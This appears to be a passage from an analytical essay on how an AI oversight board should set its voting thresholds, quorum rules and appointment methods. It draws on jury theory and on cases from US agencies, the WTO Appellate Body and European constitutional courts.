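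However, keeping members apart would not solve the problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a basic tension between voters' independence and competence. Sharing good evidence makes members better judges but less independent. For an AI board, a sensible compromise is to give everyone the company's results, commission separate tests from an outside group, and have each member write down a provisional view before the discussion begins.

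### Strategic voting under unanimity

The stop-vote figures also assume that members vote for what they believe. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that a unanimity rule can give voters a reason not to. In their model, the defendant goes free unless every juror votes to convict, so a juror's vote matters only when all the others have voted to convict. A juror who leans towards innocence may reason that so many others would not vote to convict without good evidence, and so vote to convict as well.

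An AI board that needs all seven votes to approve a release is in the same position as a jury that must be unanimous to convict. Suppose members are as accurate as before, half of all proposed releases are dangerous, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If everyone voted honestly, the board would almost never approve a dangerous release, but it would block 79% of safe ones. A member who has spotted a danger knows that their vote changes the outcome only if the other six approve. If those six are honest, they saw nothing wrong, and the member is probably mistaken.

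But if every worried member approved, the other six approvals would carry no information, and honest voting would make sense again. In the model's equilibrium, a member who spots a danger still votes to approve 68% of the time, so the board approves 12.5% of dangerous releases and blocks 37% of safe ones. With a four-vote rule and honest voting, it would approve 3.3% of dangerous releases and block 3.3% of safe ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that as a jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent person falls to zero under majority rule but not under unanimity.

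Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the prediction in a laboratory. Groups of three or six people had to work out which of two jars the experimenters were using. Each person privately drew a ball whose colour matched the jar seven times in ten, and the group then voted. Under unanimity, people whose ball pointed to "innocent" voted "guilty" about 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The model predicts 31% and 65%. Under majority rule, the observed rates were only about 6% and 21%.

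People did therefore vote strategically, but the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the model's prediction. Guarnaschelli and colleagues explain this by allowing for voting errors. When a conviction needs every vote, one person who votes honestly or carelessly can prevent it.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds two features of real juries to the model, first mistrials and then limited communication among jurors before they vote. With either change, honest voting can be each juror's best strategy under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. A board has both features if it discusses a release before voting and can return to it after a failed vote. The danger of strategic voting is therefore greatest when members vote by email without meeting, or when they believe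 that one "no" will end a project permanently.

*Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) points out that the argument against unanimity also leaves out how the threshold affects what managers propose. Suppose the members who want between 2 and 14 weeks of testing will each approve a release with up to two weeks less than they want. Managers who want to test as little as possible must then offer six weeks to win four votes, eight to win five and ten to win six. A higher threshold can thus improve a release before anyone votes on it, but only while managers expect to win the vote and so have no reason to bypass the board.

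Requiring all seven votes for approval is too strict for an AI board, because a single member could block every release. Even in the model that favours unanimity, the result depends on each member being honest and able to admit a mistake. Requiring five votes keeps part of the improvement in proposals and lets the board act even when two members refuse to agree.

### Thresholds for stopping, restarting and amending the rules

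Barbera and Jackson point out that when fewer than a majority can change a policy, two opposed groups can keep reversing each other. If three members of a seven-member board could stop a model's release and three could restart it, a divided board might stop and restart it every week. Even if restarting took four votes, the four members who opposed a stop could undo it the same day. For a stop to last, the two thresholds must add up to at least eight, such as three votes to stop and five to restart, or four for each.

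Requiring five votes to restart a model lets three members of a seven-member board keep it stopped. The case for this rule is stronger after a stop than before a first release, because the board already has some evidence of danger. If one in four stopped models is dangerous, and three members raise new alarms while four do not, the odds that the model is dangerous are 1 to 12. Keeping it stopped is then worthwhile if a missed danger is more than 12 times as harmful as further delay.

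However, three members should not be able to hold a model back indefinitely. Three votes could suspend it for only two weeks, with five votes needed to lift the suspension early and four to extend it. After an extension, restarting the model would take five votes. The rules would also have to prevent the same three members from suspending the model again on the same evidence.

These thresholds have little effect if members can easily change them. If four votes were enough to amend the rules, four members who wanted to restart a model could first lower the restart threshold to four. California's voters did something similar in 2000, when Proposition 39 lowered the threshold for school bonds from two thirds of the vote to 55%. The initiative needed only a simple majority and passed with 53.4%. Barbera and Jackson call such an arrangement "inherently unstable". The threshold for amendments therefore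 has to be at least as high as the highest threshold it protects.

Barbera and Jackson also ask how much higher it should be. In their model, each member has a fixed probability of favouring change and prefers whichever voting rule is more likely to produce the results that member wants. They call a set of rules *self-stable* if, under its own amendment procedure, no other threshold could win enough votes to replace the current one.

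A voting rule is self-stable if a group using it would not vote to replace it. When all members are equally inclined to favour change, simple majority is the only self-stable rule for a group with an odd number of members, even if every member is very cautious. When members differ, every rule can be unstable if the same threshold applies to ordinary decisions and to amendments. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters, three of whom favour change half the time and two of whom favour it less often. If the threshold were three votes, the first three would vote to lower it to two. The two more cautious voters would then have enough votes to raise it again.

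A board can keep its voting rule stable by requiring more votes to amend the rule than to take ordinary decisions. For seven members, requiring four votes for ordinary decisions and six for amendments is self-stable, meaning that too few members will want to change the rule to be able to do so, whatever their inclinations. Five votes for amendments are not always enough. Suppose five members nearly always favour releases and two nearly always oppose them. When exactly three members support a release, each of the five has about a three in five chance of being one of them, so all five would prefer ordinary decisions to need only three votes. They could make that change if amendments needed five votes, but not if they needed six.

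Barbera and Jackson's model does not show that self-stable rules are good ones, and they say this was not their aim. It also treats being overruled as equally bad for both sides, which works against requiring five votes for a restart. If the members were all equally inclined to restart AI models, they would all prefer a threshold of four, so even a unanimity requirement for amendments would not preserve the five-vote rule. A cautious restart rule lasts only as long as at least two members still believe that missing a danger is worse than a delay.

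Requiring six votes for amendments also lets any two members keep a rule that has turned out badly. The same threshold should apply to tightening the rules and to loosening them. If four votes were enough to tighten the rules but loosening them required six, four members could require unanimity for every release, and it would take six to undo the change.

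## Quorum and empty seats

A rule that requires five votes lets a full seven-member board act over two objections. But boards often have empty seats, and members in office fall ill, travel or step aside because of a conflict of interest. The rule's effect then depends on whether it counts authorised seats, members in office or members present.

### How quorum and threshold combine

If a board with seven authorised seats has a quorum of four and decides by a majority of the members present, a decision takes four votes when all seven attend but only three when four attend. These are the default quorum and voting rules for Delaware companies under section 141(b) of the state's company law, though a company's own rules may require more votes.

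Raising the quorum from four to five still lets three members decide, because three is a majority of both. The quorum must be six to guarantee that at least four agree. Each increase also leaves more meetings without a quorum. If each member independently misses one meeting in five, a seven-member board falls short of a quorum of four in 3.3% of meetings, a quorum of five in 14.8% and a quorum of six in 42.3%. A drafter who wants at least four members to support every decision should keep the quorum at four and require four votes in favour.

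Empty seats raise these failure rates quickly. The table compares two fixed quorums with one that shrinks as members leave, at the same rate of absence.

| Members in office | Meetings that fail with a quorum of four | Meetings that fail with a quorum of five | Meetings that fail if the quorum is a majority of members in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.3% | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 9.9% | 34.5% | 9.9% |
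| 5 | 26.3% | 67.2% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 100% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 10.4% |

Real boards will probably do worse than this, because absences cluster. Members take holidays in the same weeks, and one conflict of interest can disqualify several of them at once.

Vacancies also bring a fixed voting threshold closer to unanimity, as at the FEC. If a decision needs five votes on a seven-seat board, and each member independently approves 90% of sound proposals, a full board passes 97% of them. With six members, the board can pass a proposal over only one objection, and it passes 89%. With five members, all must agree and the board passes 59%, while with four it cannot pass any.

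The drafter could instead require two thirds of the members in office, rounded up. That is five votes on a full board, four on a board of five or six, and three on a board of four. The board keeps working, but whoever controls appointments can lower the number of votes needed by leaving seats empty.

### Two members deciding for five

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which settles disputes between American employers and unions, has five seats and a quorum of three. It may delegate its powers to a group of at least three members, and two members make a quorum of that group. In December 2007 the board had four members and expected to lose two within days, so it delegated all its powers to a group of three that included one of the departing members. For the next 27 months the remaining two, a Democrat and a Republican, decided cases as a quorum of that group while its third seat was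 empty.

The Supreme Court's *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010) put in doubt almost 600 decisions made by the National Labor Relations Board when it had only two members. Five justices held that a group using the board's delegated powers must keep three members, and that Congress had not authorised two remaining members to carry on alone. Otherwise, they reasoned, the board could satisfy the law by including a third member one minute before that member's term ended. They accepted that two members could decide a case if the third stepped aside from it, because the group would still have three members.

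The four dissenters thought a quorum rule should treat an absence the same way whether it results from illness, a conflict of interest or an empty seat. They also argued that Congress might well prefer decisions by three members but still accept decisions by two rather than no decisions at all.

Later events give the dissenters some support. The NLRB's *Two-Member Cases* lists 595 decisions. *NLRB Issues First Decisions in Remanded Cases* (Cary, 2010) reports that three-member panels, each including the two original members, reheard the first four cases and unanimously reached the same result each time. Four cases are a small sample, and the original two members were unlikely to change their minds. But the two came from opposing parties and could decide only when they agreed, which gave employers and unions a safeguard that two members of the same party would not have provided.

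In January 2012, President Obama appointed three members to the board without Senate confirmation, using a constitutional power to fill vacancies while the Senate is in recess. The Senate was holding brief sessions every few days at the time. According to SCOTUSblog's *National Labor Relations Board v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the appointments were invalid, because the Senate is in session when it says it is, provided that it can do business under its own rules, and a three-day break was too short to count as a recess. The three members therefore could not count towards the quorum. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Practical Implications of Noel Canning on the National Labor Relations Board*, the board issued roughly 700 decisions between January 2012 and August 2013.

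When an AI board's decision costs someone money, that person or company has a reason to look for a defect in the board's appointments. If the board orders a company to delay releasing a model, for example, a court that finds such a defect could cancel the order. An invalid approval is harder to repair, because people may have already downloaded the model by the time a court rules. The board should therefore record in the minutes, before it votes, that it has a quorum and that each appointment is valid. Its rules could also set a short period, such as 30 days, after which nobody may challenge a decision on these grounds.

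### Long gaps

After losing twice in court, the labour board did not try to decide cases with two members in 2025. President Trump had fired board member Gwynne Wilcox that January. A court reinstated her, but the Supreme Court soon suspended that order. The Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum* counts 345 days without a quorum. The quorum returned when two new members took their oaths on January 7, 2026, as the NLRB announced in *James Murphy and Scott Mayer Sworn in as Board Members* (2026). They faced hundreds of undecided cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board* (2026).

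The board regained a quorum but not all of its power, because by custom it overturns its own precedents only with three votes in favour. Morgan Lewis' *The Board Is Back* (2025) noted that the restored board, with two Republicans and one Democrat, could decide cases but lacked the three-member majority needed to overturn Biden-era precedents. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* expected the board to start rethinking those precedents. The three-vote custom thus protected settled policy while the board was small, because the two new members could not reverse it alone.

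The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees whose agencies have dismissed or disciplined them, went without a quorum for much longer. It has three seats and needs two members to decide cases. From January 2017 it had one member, Mark Robbins, who kept reading files and recording votes for a future colleague to join. He left at the end of February 2019 before any colleague arrived, so his votes had no effect, and the board had no members until March 2022. By then about 3,800 cases were waiting. The board's administrative judges kept issuing initial rulings throughout, but employees and agencies that appealed to the board got no decision.

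The FEC has lacked a quorum for 19 months. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reports that more than 300 enforcement matters are waiting, and that about a third of them are close to the five-year limit, after which the commission can no longer seek civil penalties. The commission's staff still publish campaign finance reports and flag excessive contributions, but nobody can act on what they find. The Senate was due to vote on the evening of December 7, 2026, on the two nominees who would bring the commission to four members. Even then, one resignation could leave it without a quorum again.

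Long gaps also do damage that new members cannot quickly repair. The FEC's annual financial report, which Greenwood quotes, estimates that the agency lost 229 years of institutional knowledge through staff departures in the 2026 fiscal year. An AI board that depends on a few expert testers could lose them within months if they have no work.

### Removing members

Two of the three FEC members who left in early 2025 resigned, but the president dismissed the third, as happened at the labour board. Until 2026, federal law appeared to let the president remove members of such agencies only for a cause such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had approved this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

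On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. The majority held that anyone who exercises the president's executive power must answer to the president, who may dismiss them at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep their protection under *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. The dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

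The ruling concerns public officials and does not govern a company's own oversight board, but it matters a good deal for a future American AI regulator. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress created many agencies on the assumption that they would be partly independent of the White House. Drafters can no longer rely on fixed terms to provide that independence, so they must rely more on the quorum and the voting threshold.

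How much a board with empty seats can do depends on whether its quorum is fixed. The US National Labor Relations Board has a fixed quorum of three, and one dismissal stopped all its decisions. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can order recalls of dangerous products, has a quorum that shrinks as seats empty. It has five seats and normally needs three members, but two are enough if only three are in office or, for up to six months, if only two are. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic commissioners. The two Republicans still had a quorum and carried on. A court reinstated the three in June, the Supreme Court suspended that order in July, and one of the Republicans left in August, leaving a single commissioner.

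A power to dismiss members can cause deadlock if the quorum is fixed, or capture if the quorum shrinks as seats empty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, came close to deadlock in 2025. It has five seats and needs three members present to do business. After President Trump dismissed one commissioner in June and another resigned that summer, three remained, and one member's illness could have stopped the commission's work.

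The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to the ruling with stricter quorums, which would let the Senate halt an agency by refusing to confirm nominees. Congress could also require supermajorities, which would usually make the president's party win over at least one member from the other side. Both ideas depend on the president wanting the agency to act. A president who prefers inaction loses little when the agency lacks a quorum, and can cause that by dismissing a few members. Quorum rules give better protection if whoever can dismiss members dislikes the default outcome, such as no release without approval.

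### Breaking a quorum on purpose

Members can use a quorum rule to block a vote they would lose. On a board with five members in office and a quorum of four, two members can prevent a vote on stopping a release by not attending.

Legislators have long stayed away to deny a quorum. The Texas House of Representatives needs two thirds of its 150 members present to do business. In August 2025 more than 50 Democrats left the state to block a map of congressional districts drawn to favour Republicans. The House passed it after they returned about two weeks later. Oregon's legislature also has a two-thirds quorum, and in 2022 the state's voters barred legislators with ten or more unexcused absences from serving another term. The penalty did not prevent Republican senators from walking out for six weeks the following year. They won concessions on bills about abortion and guns, but ten of them lost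 the right to serve another term.

In December 2011 the US National Labor Relations Board had exactly three members, the minimum for a quorum. Two of them voted electronically for a rule to speed up union elections. The third, Brian Hayes, had opposed the rule at an earlier stage and did not vote. In May 2012 a federal judge struck the rule down in *Chamber of Commerce v. NLRB* because only two members had taken part. The judge indicated that Hayes might have counted towards the quorum if he had actively abstained.

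The simplest defence is to require a fixed number of votes in favour and to count as present any member who received proper notice. Staying away then has the same effect as voting "no". However, a chair could use the notice rule to hold meetings that opponents cannot attend. Another defence is to hold a second meeting a week later if the first lacks a quorum. The second meeting has a quorum of three and may vote only on the motions already announced. Members who stayed away from the first meeting can attend the second and object, but they can no longer stop the vote by their absence.

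Resigning can obstruct a board for longer than missing a meeting because the seat stays empty. If two of five members resign from a board with a fixed quorum of four, the other three cannot act until somebody fills a seat. If the quorum shrinks with the number of sitting members, the same two resignations leave the remaining three in control. Members who might resign in protest, as most of Axon's ethics board did, should know which rule applies to them. Under a fixed quorum, expelling members for repeated absence also makes the next meeting harder to hold.

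### Keeping a short-handed board working

Five remedies are in common use, and each of them gives somebody an opening.

The simplest way to keep seats filled is a holdover rule, which lets members serve past the end of their terms until a successor takes over. Directors of Delaware companies do this by default, and so do FEC commissioners. Ellen Weintraub's term on the commission ended in 2007, and she was still serving when President Trump dismissed her in 2025. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no holdover rule, so when David Wright's term ended on June 30, 2025, his seat was empty for about four weeks until the Senate confirmed him again. Long extensions are risky because a member whose seat depends on the appointer's continued inaction has a reason to please the appointer.

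A time limit on holdovers reduces that dependence but does not fill the seat. The Merit Systems Protection Board lets members stay one extra year, and Robbins had to leave when his ran out. A limit is therefore useful only if its expiry triggers another step, such as transferring the appointment power to someone else.

Alternates are substitutes chosen in advance to attend when a member cannot. The committee that sets American interest rates has them for the five seats that belong to regional Reserve Banks. On a full seven-member board with a quorum of five, adding two alternates who can replace any member and are available as often as members are would cut the failure rate from 14.8% to 2.0%. But members who can choose when to be absent can also choose who votes. A member who wants a release to go ahead without being responsible for it could send a more willing alternate. A chair who picks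 the alternate for each meeting has even more influence. Drafters can address this by fixing the order in which alternates serve and having the same appointer choose both the member and the alternate. Alternates should not fill vacant seats for long, or the appointer will feel no pressure to make a permanent choice.

A board can also delegate its powers to a smaller panel, which is easier to assemble. If four members of a seven-member board choose a panel of three from among themselves, and two votes decide, then two people can act for the board and the three outvoted members have no say in the decision. Drawing the panel by lot or giving the minority one seat removes most of this danger. The rules should also cover what happens to the panel if the board loses its quorum, because the labour board's arrangement failed on that point.

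Staff can keep using powers a board has delegated to them after the board loses its quorum. In *New Process Steel*, the US Supreme Court expressly left open whether earlier delegations to the general counsel and regional directors of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) remained valid without a quorum. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that regional directors could keep running union elections while the board had no quorum. National Law Review's *Mountain of Work* (2026) reports that delegations kept part of the agency working through 2025. The board's first decision after regaining a quorum left in place a regional director's ruling on an election, according to Frantz Ward's *What Can Employers Expect From the New NLRB Quorum?* (2026).

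This worked because the staff were applying settled rules to individual cases and the board could review their decisions later. Letting an AI board's staff approve the release of a new model would be much riskier. A departing majority could also entrench its views by giving broad powers to a director who shares them. And if the company employs the staff, it can dismiss them. An AI board's staff could safely have the power to delay a release or enforce existing conditions if their contracts are with the board and any delegation made by a board with too few members for a quorum expires after a few months.

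The last column of the attendance table suggests that a board stays open longest when its quorum shrinks with vacancies. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, has five seats, but its regulations lower the quorum to the number of members in office when there are fewer than three. From May 2020 through the end of 2021, its only member, Katherine Lemos, could make a quorum alone. This is tolerable for an investigator, since the board can only recommend changes and a later report can correct a bad one. On a board that approves releases, the same rule would let an appointer reduce the membership to one friendly person, who could then approve releases alone.

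If the quorum shrinks as seats empty, a fixed minimum can keep too few members from making decisions. On a board of seven, the quorum could be a majority of the members in office but never fewer than three, with at least three votes needed for any decision. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's six-month limit on two-member decisions is also useful, because it gives people who benefit from a vacancy a reason not to prolong it. Drafters could also limit the lower quorum to decisions that the full board can reverse, such as a short suspension.

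Remote meetings can reduce absences but don't fill vacancies. Delaware directors who join by telephone or video count as present if all participants can hear each other. If remote attendance cut each member's absences from 20% to 5%, a full board would miss a quorum of five in 0.4% of meetings. That would be a larger gain than alternates would bring, at almost no cost.

A chair who can call a meeting with an hour's notice can choose a time when opponents are asleep or on a plane, and can ask the rest to vote on test results they have not had time to read. Requiring a day's notice that includes the exact motion would prevent most of this abuse. In an emergency, the board could meet sooner but could only suspend a model, and the suspension would end after a few days unless a meeting with ordinary notice confirmed it. Any three members should be able to call such a meeting, since a chair who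 sides with the company could otherwise prevent one by not calling it.

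## Choosing who appoints members, and what happens if they do not

Holdovers, alternates and smaller quorums keep a board running while a seat is empty, but only the appointer can fill the seat. Some ways of appointing members tend to leave seats empty, while others fill them quickly with people who think alike. A *fallback appointment rule* transfers the power to fill a seat, or lowers the number of votes needed, if the appointer misses a deadline. This helps fill empty seats, but it also changes how people bargain before the deadline, and a badly chosen fallback can produce a one-sided board.

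### Five ways to fill a seat

The table compares five methods for a board with seven seats.

| Method | Who can keep a seat empty | Who can fill the board with allies |
|---|---|---|
| One appointer | The appointer | The appointer |
| Seats split among appointers | Each appointer, for its own seats | Any appointers who together hold four seats |
| Supermajority vote of a larger body | A blocking minority of the voters | A party that holds the supermajority alone |
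| Choice from an expert panel's shortlist | The appointer or the panel | Whoever selects the panel |
| Self-perpetuating body | Half of the remaining members | A majority of the sitting members |

A single appointer needs nobody's agreement, so a seat stays empty only through neglect or on purpose. The drawback is that the appointer can choose a majority of a seven-member board once four seats have come up. Staggered terms delay this. If members serve seven years and one term ends each year, a new appointer needs four years to choose a majority, provided that nobody leaves early and the appointer cannot dismiss anyone. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, drafters of a US federal agency's rules can no longer assume that the appointer cannot dismiss members.

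In Albania, the president, the parliament and the High Court each choose three of the constitutional court's nine judges, according to the Venice Commission (2020), the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. No appointer can choose a majority, and if one does nothing, only three seats are left empty. A seven-member board could split its seats three, two and two. Any two appointers working together would then control a majority, and if the one with three seats refused to fill them, the other four members would all have to attend to make a quorum of four. Splitting the seats gives less protection when one appointer has more than half of them, as Anthropic's trust does with four of seven.

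If two appointers must agree on every member, either can keep every seat empty, as the US president and Senate can with the Federal Election Commission. But requiring agreement favours candidates both can tolerate, whereas an appointer with its own seats can send loyal delegates.

A supermajority vote works like joint consent between parties, unless one side already has enough votes. If the governing parties hold 55 of 100 seats in a parliament, they need 12 opposition votes under a two-thirds rule but only five under a three-fifths rule. Under the two-thirds rule, any 34 members can block every candidate. The Venice Commission's *Joint Opinion on the 2020 Amendments to the Electoral Legislation*, on Hungary, notes that such rules exist to make the majority and opposition seek agreement, and that they fail if a ruling coalition with enough votes of its own does not try. The same threshold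 can therefore lead to a stalemate or a one-sided body, depending on how many seats the ruling coalition holds.

An expert panel that draws up a shortlist keeps out unqualified candidates, but it gives much of the power over appointments to whoever selects the panel. Albania picks its panel, the Justice Appointments Council, by lot from judges and prosecutors, which makes the panel hard to pack with allies. The appointer can still refuse every name, so a shortlist prevents a stalemate only if the rules also set a deadline.

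In a self-perpetuating body, sitting members choose their own successors, so no outsider can leave seats empty by failing to appoint anyone. This method can fail when the members disagree. Suppose a seven-member board splits four to three on how cautious to be, and the remaining members choose each successor by majority. If one of the three leaves first, the four outvote the remaining two and choose an ally, which gives them a five-to-two majority. If one of the four leaves first, the board splits three to three and cannot choose anyone. Letting departing members vote on their successors avoids the tie, but then the four can replace each opponent who leaves with an ally. OpenAI's board, which chose its own members, failed to agree on new ones in 2023 and left seats unfilled. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors.

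### An appeals body without judges

The longest of the recent stalemates is at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose Appellate Body hears appeals in trade disputes between governments. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* gives the Appellate Body seven seats and assigns three members to each case. The treaty requires governments to fill vacancies as they arise, but sets no deadline and names no one to make appointments if governments do not. Governments choose the members by consensus, so any one government can block an appointment by objecting.

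The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body under several presidents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, the Obama administration blocked some reappointments, but governments later filled those seats by consensus. The first Trump administration blocked appointments as members' terms ended, and in December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case. It has heard no appeals since, and its last member left a year later.

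The United States complains that the WTO's Appellate Body exceeded its powers. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry (METI), lists objections including missed 90-day deadlines, members who finished cases after their terms had ended, and rulings that created obligations governments had never accepted. The complaint deserves some weight. Governments can overrule the body's reading of a treaty only with a three-quarters majority, so refusing appointments was the strongest pressure a single government could apply. But the refusals have not brought a settlement. In 2019 the United States rejected a compromise drafted by New Zealand's ambassador, saying that governments had not discussed why the body had departed from its rules. On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, to start filling the seats, and the United States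 refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

The damage comes from the default outcome, which lets a losing government stop a case by appealing to the empty Appellate Body. A ruling by a panel, the WTO's court of first instance, cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. Governments had made 26 such appeals by the end of March 2025, according to METI. Requests for consultations, the first step in a dispute, fell from 105 in 2015–2019 to 38 in 2020–2024. The pandemic and other changes in trade policy may explain part of the fall, and the number of disputes that governments settled or dropped rose from 11 to 20. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States blocked appointments for the 95th time and also appealed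 a ruling on its own tax credits to the empty body.

In April 2020 the European Union and a group of partners worked around the problem by agreeing to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. By September 2026 the arrangement had 62 members accounting for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). It binds only governments that join, and the United States has not joined.

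Other parts of the same treaty prevent blocking much better. If the two sides in a dispute cannot agree on panel members within 20 days, either may ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them. Governments adopt a panel's ruling unless they all agree to reject it, so no single government can veto it. But the drafters let individual governments block appointments to the appeals body, and one refusal there can now undo both of these protections.

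### Supermajority votes in Spain, Montenegro and Germany

Spain's General Council of the Judiciary appoints senior judges and disciplines the rest. Each chamber of parliament elects ten of the council's twenty members to five-year terms by a three-fifths vote. The members' terms ended in December 2018, but the two main parties could not agree on successors, so the old members stayed. Parliament had chosen them in 2013, when the conservative People's Party had a majority, so the delay kept in place a council that suited that party, which was by then in opposition.

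The government tried two ways to end the stalemate. In 2020 the governing parties proposed letting an absolute majority elect most of the members if three fifths could not agree, but they withdrew the bill after European criticism. In 2021 they passed a law that barred a council with an expired term from making senior appointments. This made delay more harmful, but mainly to the courts, and by 2024 almost a third of the Supreme Court's seats were empty. The main parties made a deal that year, at the urging and with the help of the European Commission, as the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Setting Standards on Judicial Councils* recounts. The supermajority rule had led to a balanced council, with each side proposing ten of the new members, but that balance also made the council prone to ties, and the members took until September to agree on a president.

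Montenegro's rules already had a lower second threshold. Parliament elects judges of the seven-member Constitutional Court by two thirds, or by three fifths in a second vote at least a month later. In September 2022 a retirement left the court with three judges, too few to decide cases. For almost six months it could not rule on election appeals or on whether the president had violated the constitution, according to Institut Alternativa, a Montenegrin research group. Parliament elected three judges at the sixth attempt, in February 2023.

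The lower threshold failed because no bloc could meet it alone. In a parliament of 81 members, it reduced the votes needed from 54 (two thirds) to 49 (three fifths), but the second vote still required a cross-party deal. The parties reached one after warnings from the European Union and three weeks before a presidential election, when a court unable to hear election disputes would have been a problem for every party.

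Germany's two chambers of parliament, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, each elect half of the Federal Constitutional Court's 16 judges by a two-thirds majority, according to the broadcaster DW. In July 2025 the Bundestag was due to elect three. A committee had approved all of them, but many conservative members refused to support Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, the candidate of their Social Democratic coalition partners, mainly because of her views on abortion law. The Bundestag postponed all three elections, according to OSW's *Germany* (2025). Brosius-Gersdorf withdrew in August, and the Social Democrats named another candidate. On September 25 all three candidates won, with 424 to 446 votes, as the Corte costituzionale's *Il Bundestag elegge tre nuovi giudici costituzionali* (2025) records.

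This stalemate lasted eleven weeks and strained the governing coalition far more than the court, because German judges stay in office until their successors arrive. Holdover had caused a long delay in Spain but did not in Germany. One likely reason is that the dispute was between partners who needed each other to govern, so neither gained much by keeping the old judges.

Germany has also adopted a fallback for filling seats on its constitutional court. Hamenstädt, in *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, notes that the Bundestag approved the constitutional amendment creating it on December 19, 2024, three days after the chancellor lost a confidence vote there. The parties thus agreed on the rule when none of them could be sure who would need it. If a chamber has not replaced a judge within two months of the vacancy, the court proposes candidates. If the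 chamber has not elected anyone three months after the proposals, either chamber may fill the seat. If the court takes a month to make its proposals, the first chamber has about six months before the other can act.

The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes und des Untersuchungsausschussgesetzes* (2024), the bill that set these deadlines, was meant to fill seats while keeping the two-thirds threshold throughout. The fallback changes who votes. State governments cast the votes in the Bundesrat, so a party with a third of the Bundestag's seats has no say there unless it helps govern a state. The rule would not help if the same parties could block both chambers. Nobody needed it in 2025, so its effect on a real dispute is still unknown.

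### The US Senate's simple majority

The United States Senate resolved stalemates over nominees by permanently lowering the number of votes needed to end debate. Confirming a judge had always taken a simple majority, but ending debate took 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators could prevent a confirmation vote. In November 2013 Republicans were blocking three nominees to an important appeals court. The Democratic majority voted 52 to 48 to let a simple majority end debate on all nominations except those to the Supreme Court, and the Senate confirmed the three nominees within two months. In April 2017 a Republican majority extended the change to Supreme Court nominations so it could confirm Neil Gorsuch.

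The change made it much easier to fill seats when one party held both the presidency and the Senate, and that party no longer needed to find candidates the other could accept. The Senate confirmed Ruth Bader Ginsburg by 96 votes to 3 in 1993, but the three justices who followed Gorsuch won 50, 52 and 53 votes. The change cannot explain the whole difference, since Samuel Alito won only 58 votes in 2006, under the old threshold.

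Requiring only a simple majority also doesn't prevent deadlock when the Senate majority opposes the president. In 2016 Republican leaders refused to hold a vote on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee, and the seat stayed empty for over a year, until Gorsuch took it. And because a simple majority was enough to abolish the 60-vote rule, the rule protected the minority only while the majority chose to keep it. Germany has a similar weakness. Sauer, an expert witness before the Bundestag, supported the fallback in principle but wanted the constitution to include both the fallback and the two-thirds requirement, because an ordinary majority can otherwise remove them.

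### How a fallback changes the bargaining

Suppose a company and a government ministry must agree on who fills a seat on an AI board. Candidates range from 0, the most lenient towards the company, to 10, the strictest. The company wants a 0 and the ministry a 10, and each side loses one point for every step between the appointee and its favourite. Each will accept any candidate who is at least as good for it as the result of not agreeing.

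If the seat stays empty, and each side finds that as bad as losing eight points, the company accepts anyone up to 8 and the ministry accepts anyone from 2 up, so they can compromise on anyone from 2 to 8. If the company may instead choose alone after 60 days, and each side loses one point by waiting, the company rejects everyone above 1 because it can wait and appoint a 0. The ministry would lose eleven points if the deadline passed, so it would accept anybody. They may well agree before the deadline, but only on someone the company likes.

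| If they do not agree | Company accepts | Ministry accepts | Candidates acceptable to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat stays empty, which costs each side 8 points | 0 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 8 |
| Seat stays empty, which costs the company only 2 points | 0 to 2 | 2 to 10 | 2 only |
| Company chooses alone after 60 days | 0 to 1 | Anyone | 0 to 1 |
| Neutral person appoints a 5 after 60 days | 0 to 6 | 4 to 10 | 4 to 6 |
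| Coin toss between a 0 and a 10 after 60 days | 0 to 6 | 4 to 10 | 4 to 6 |

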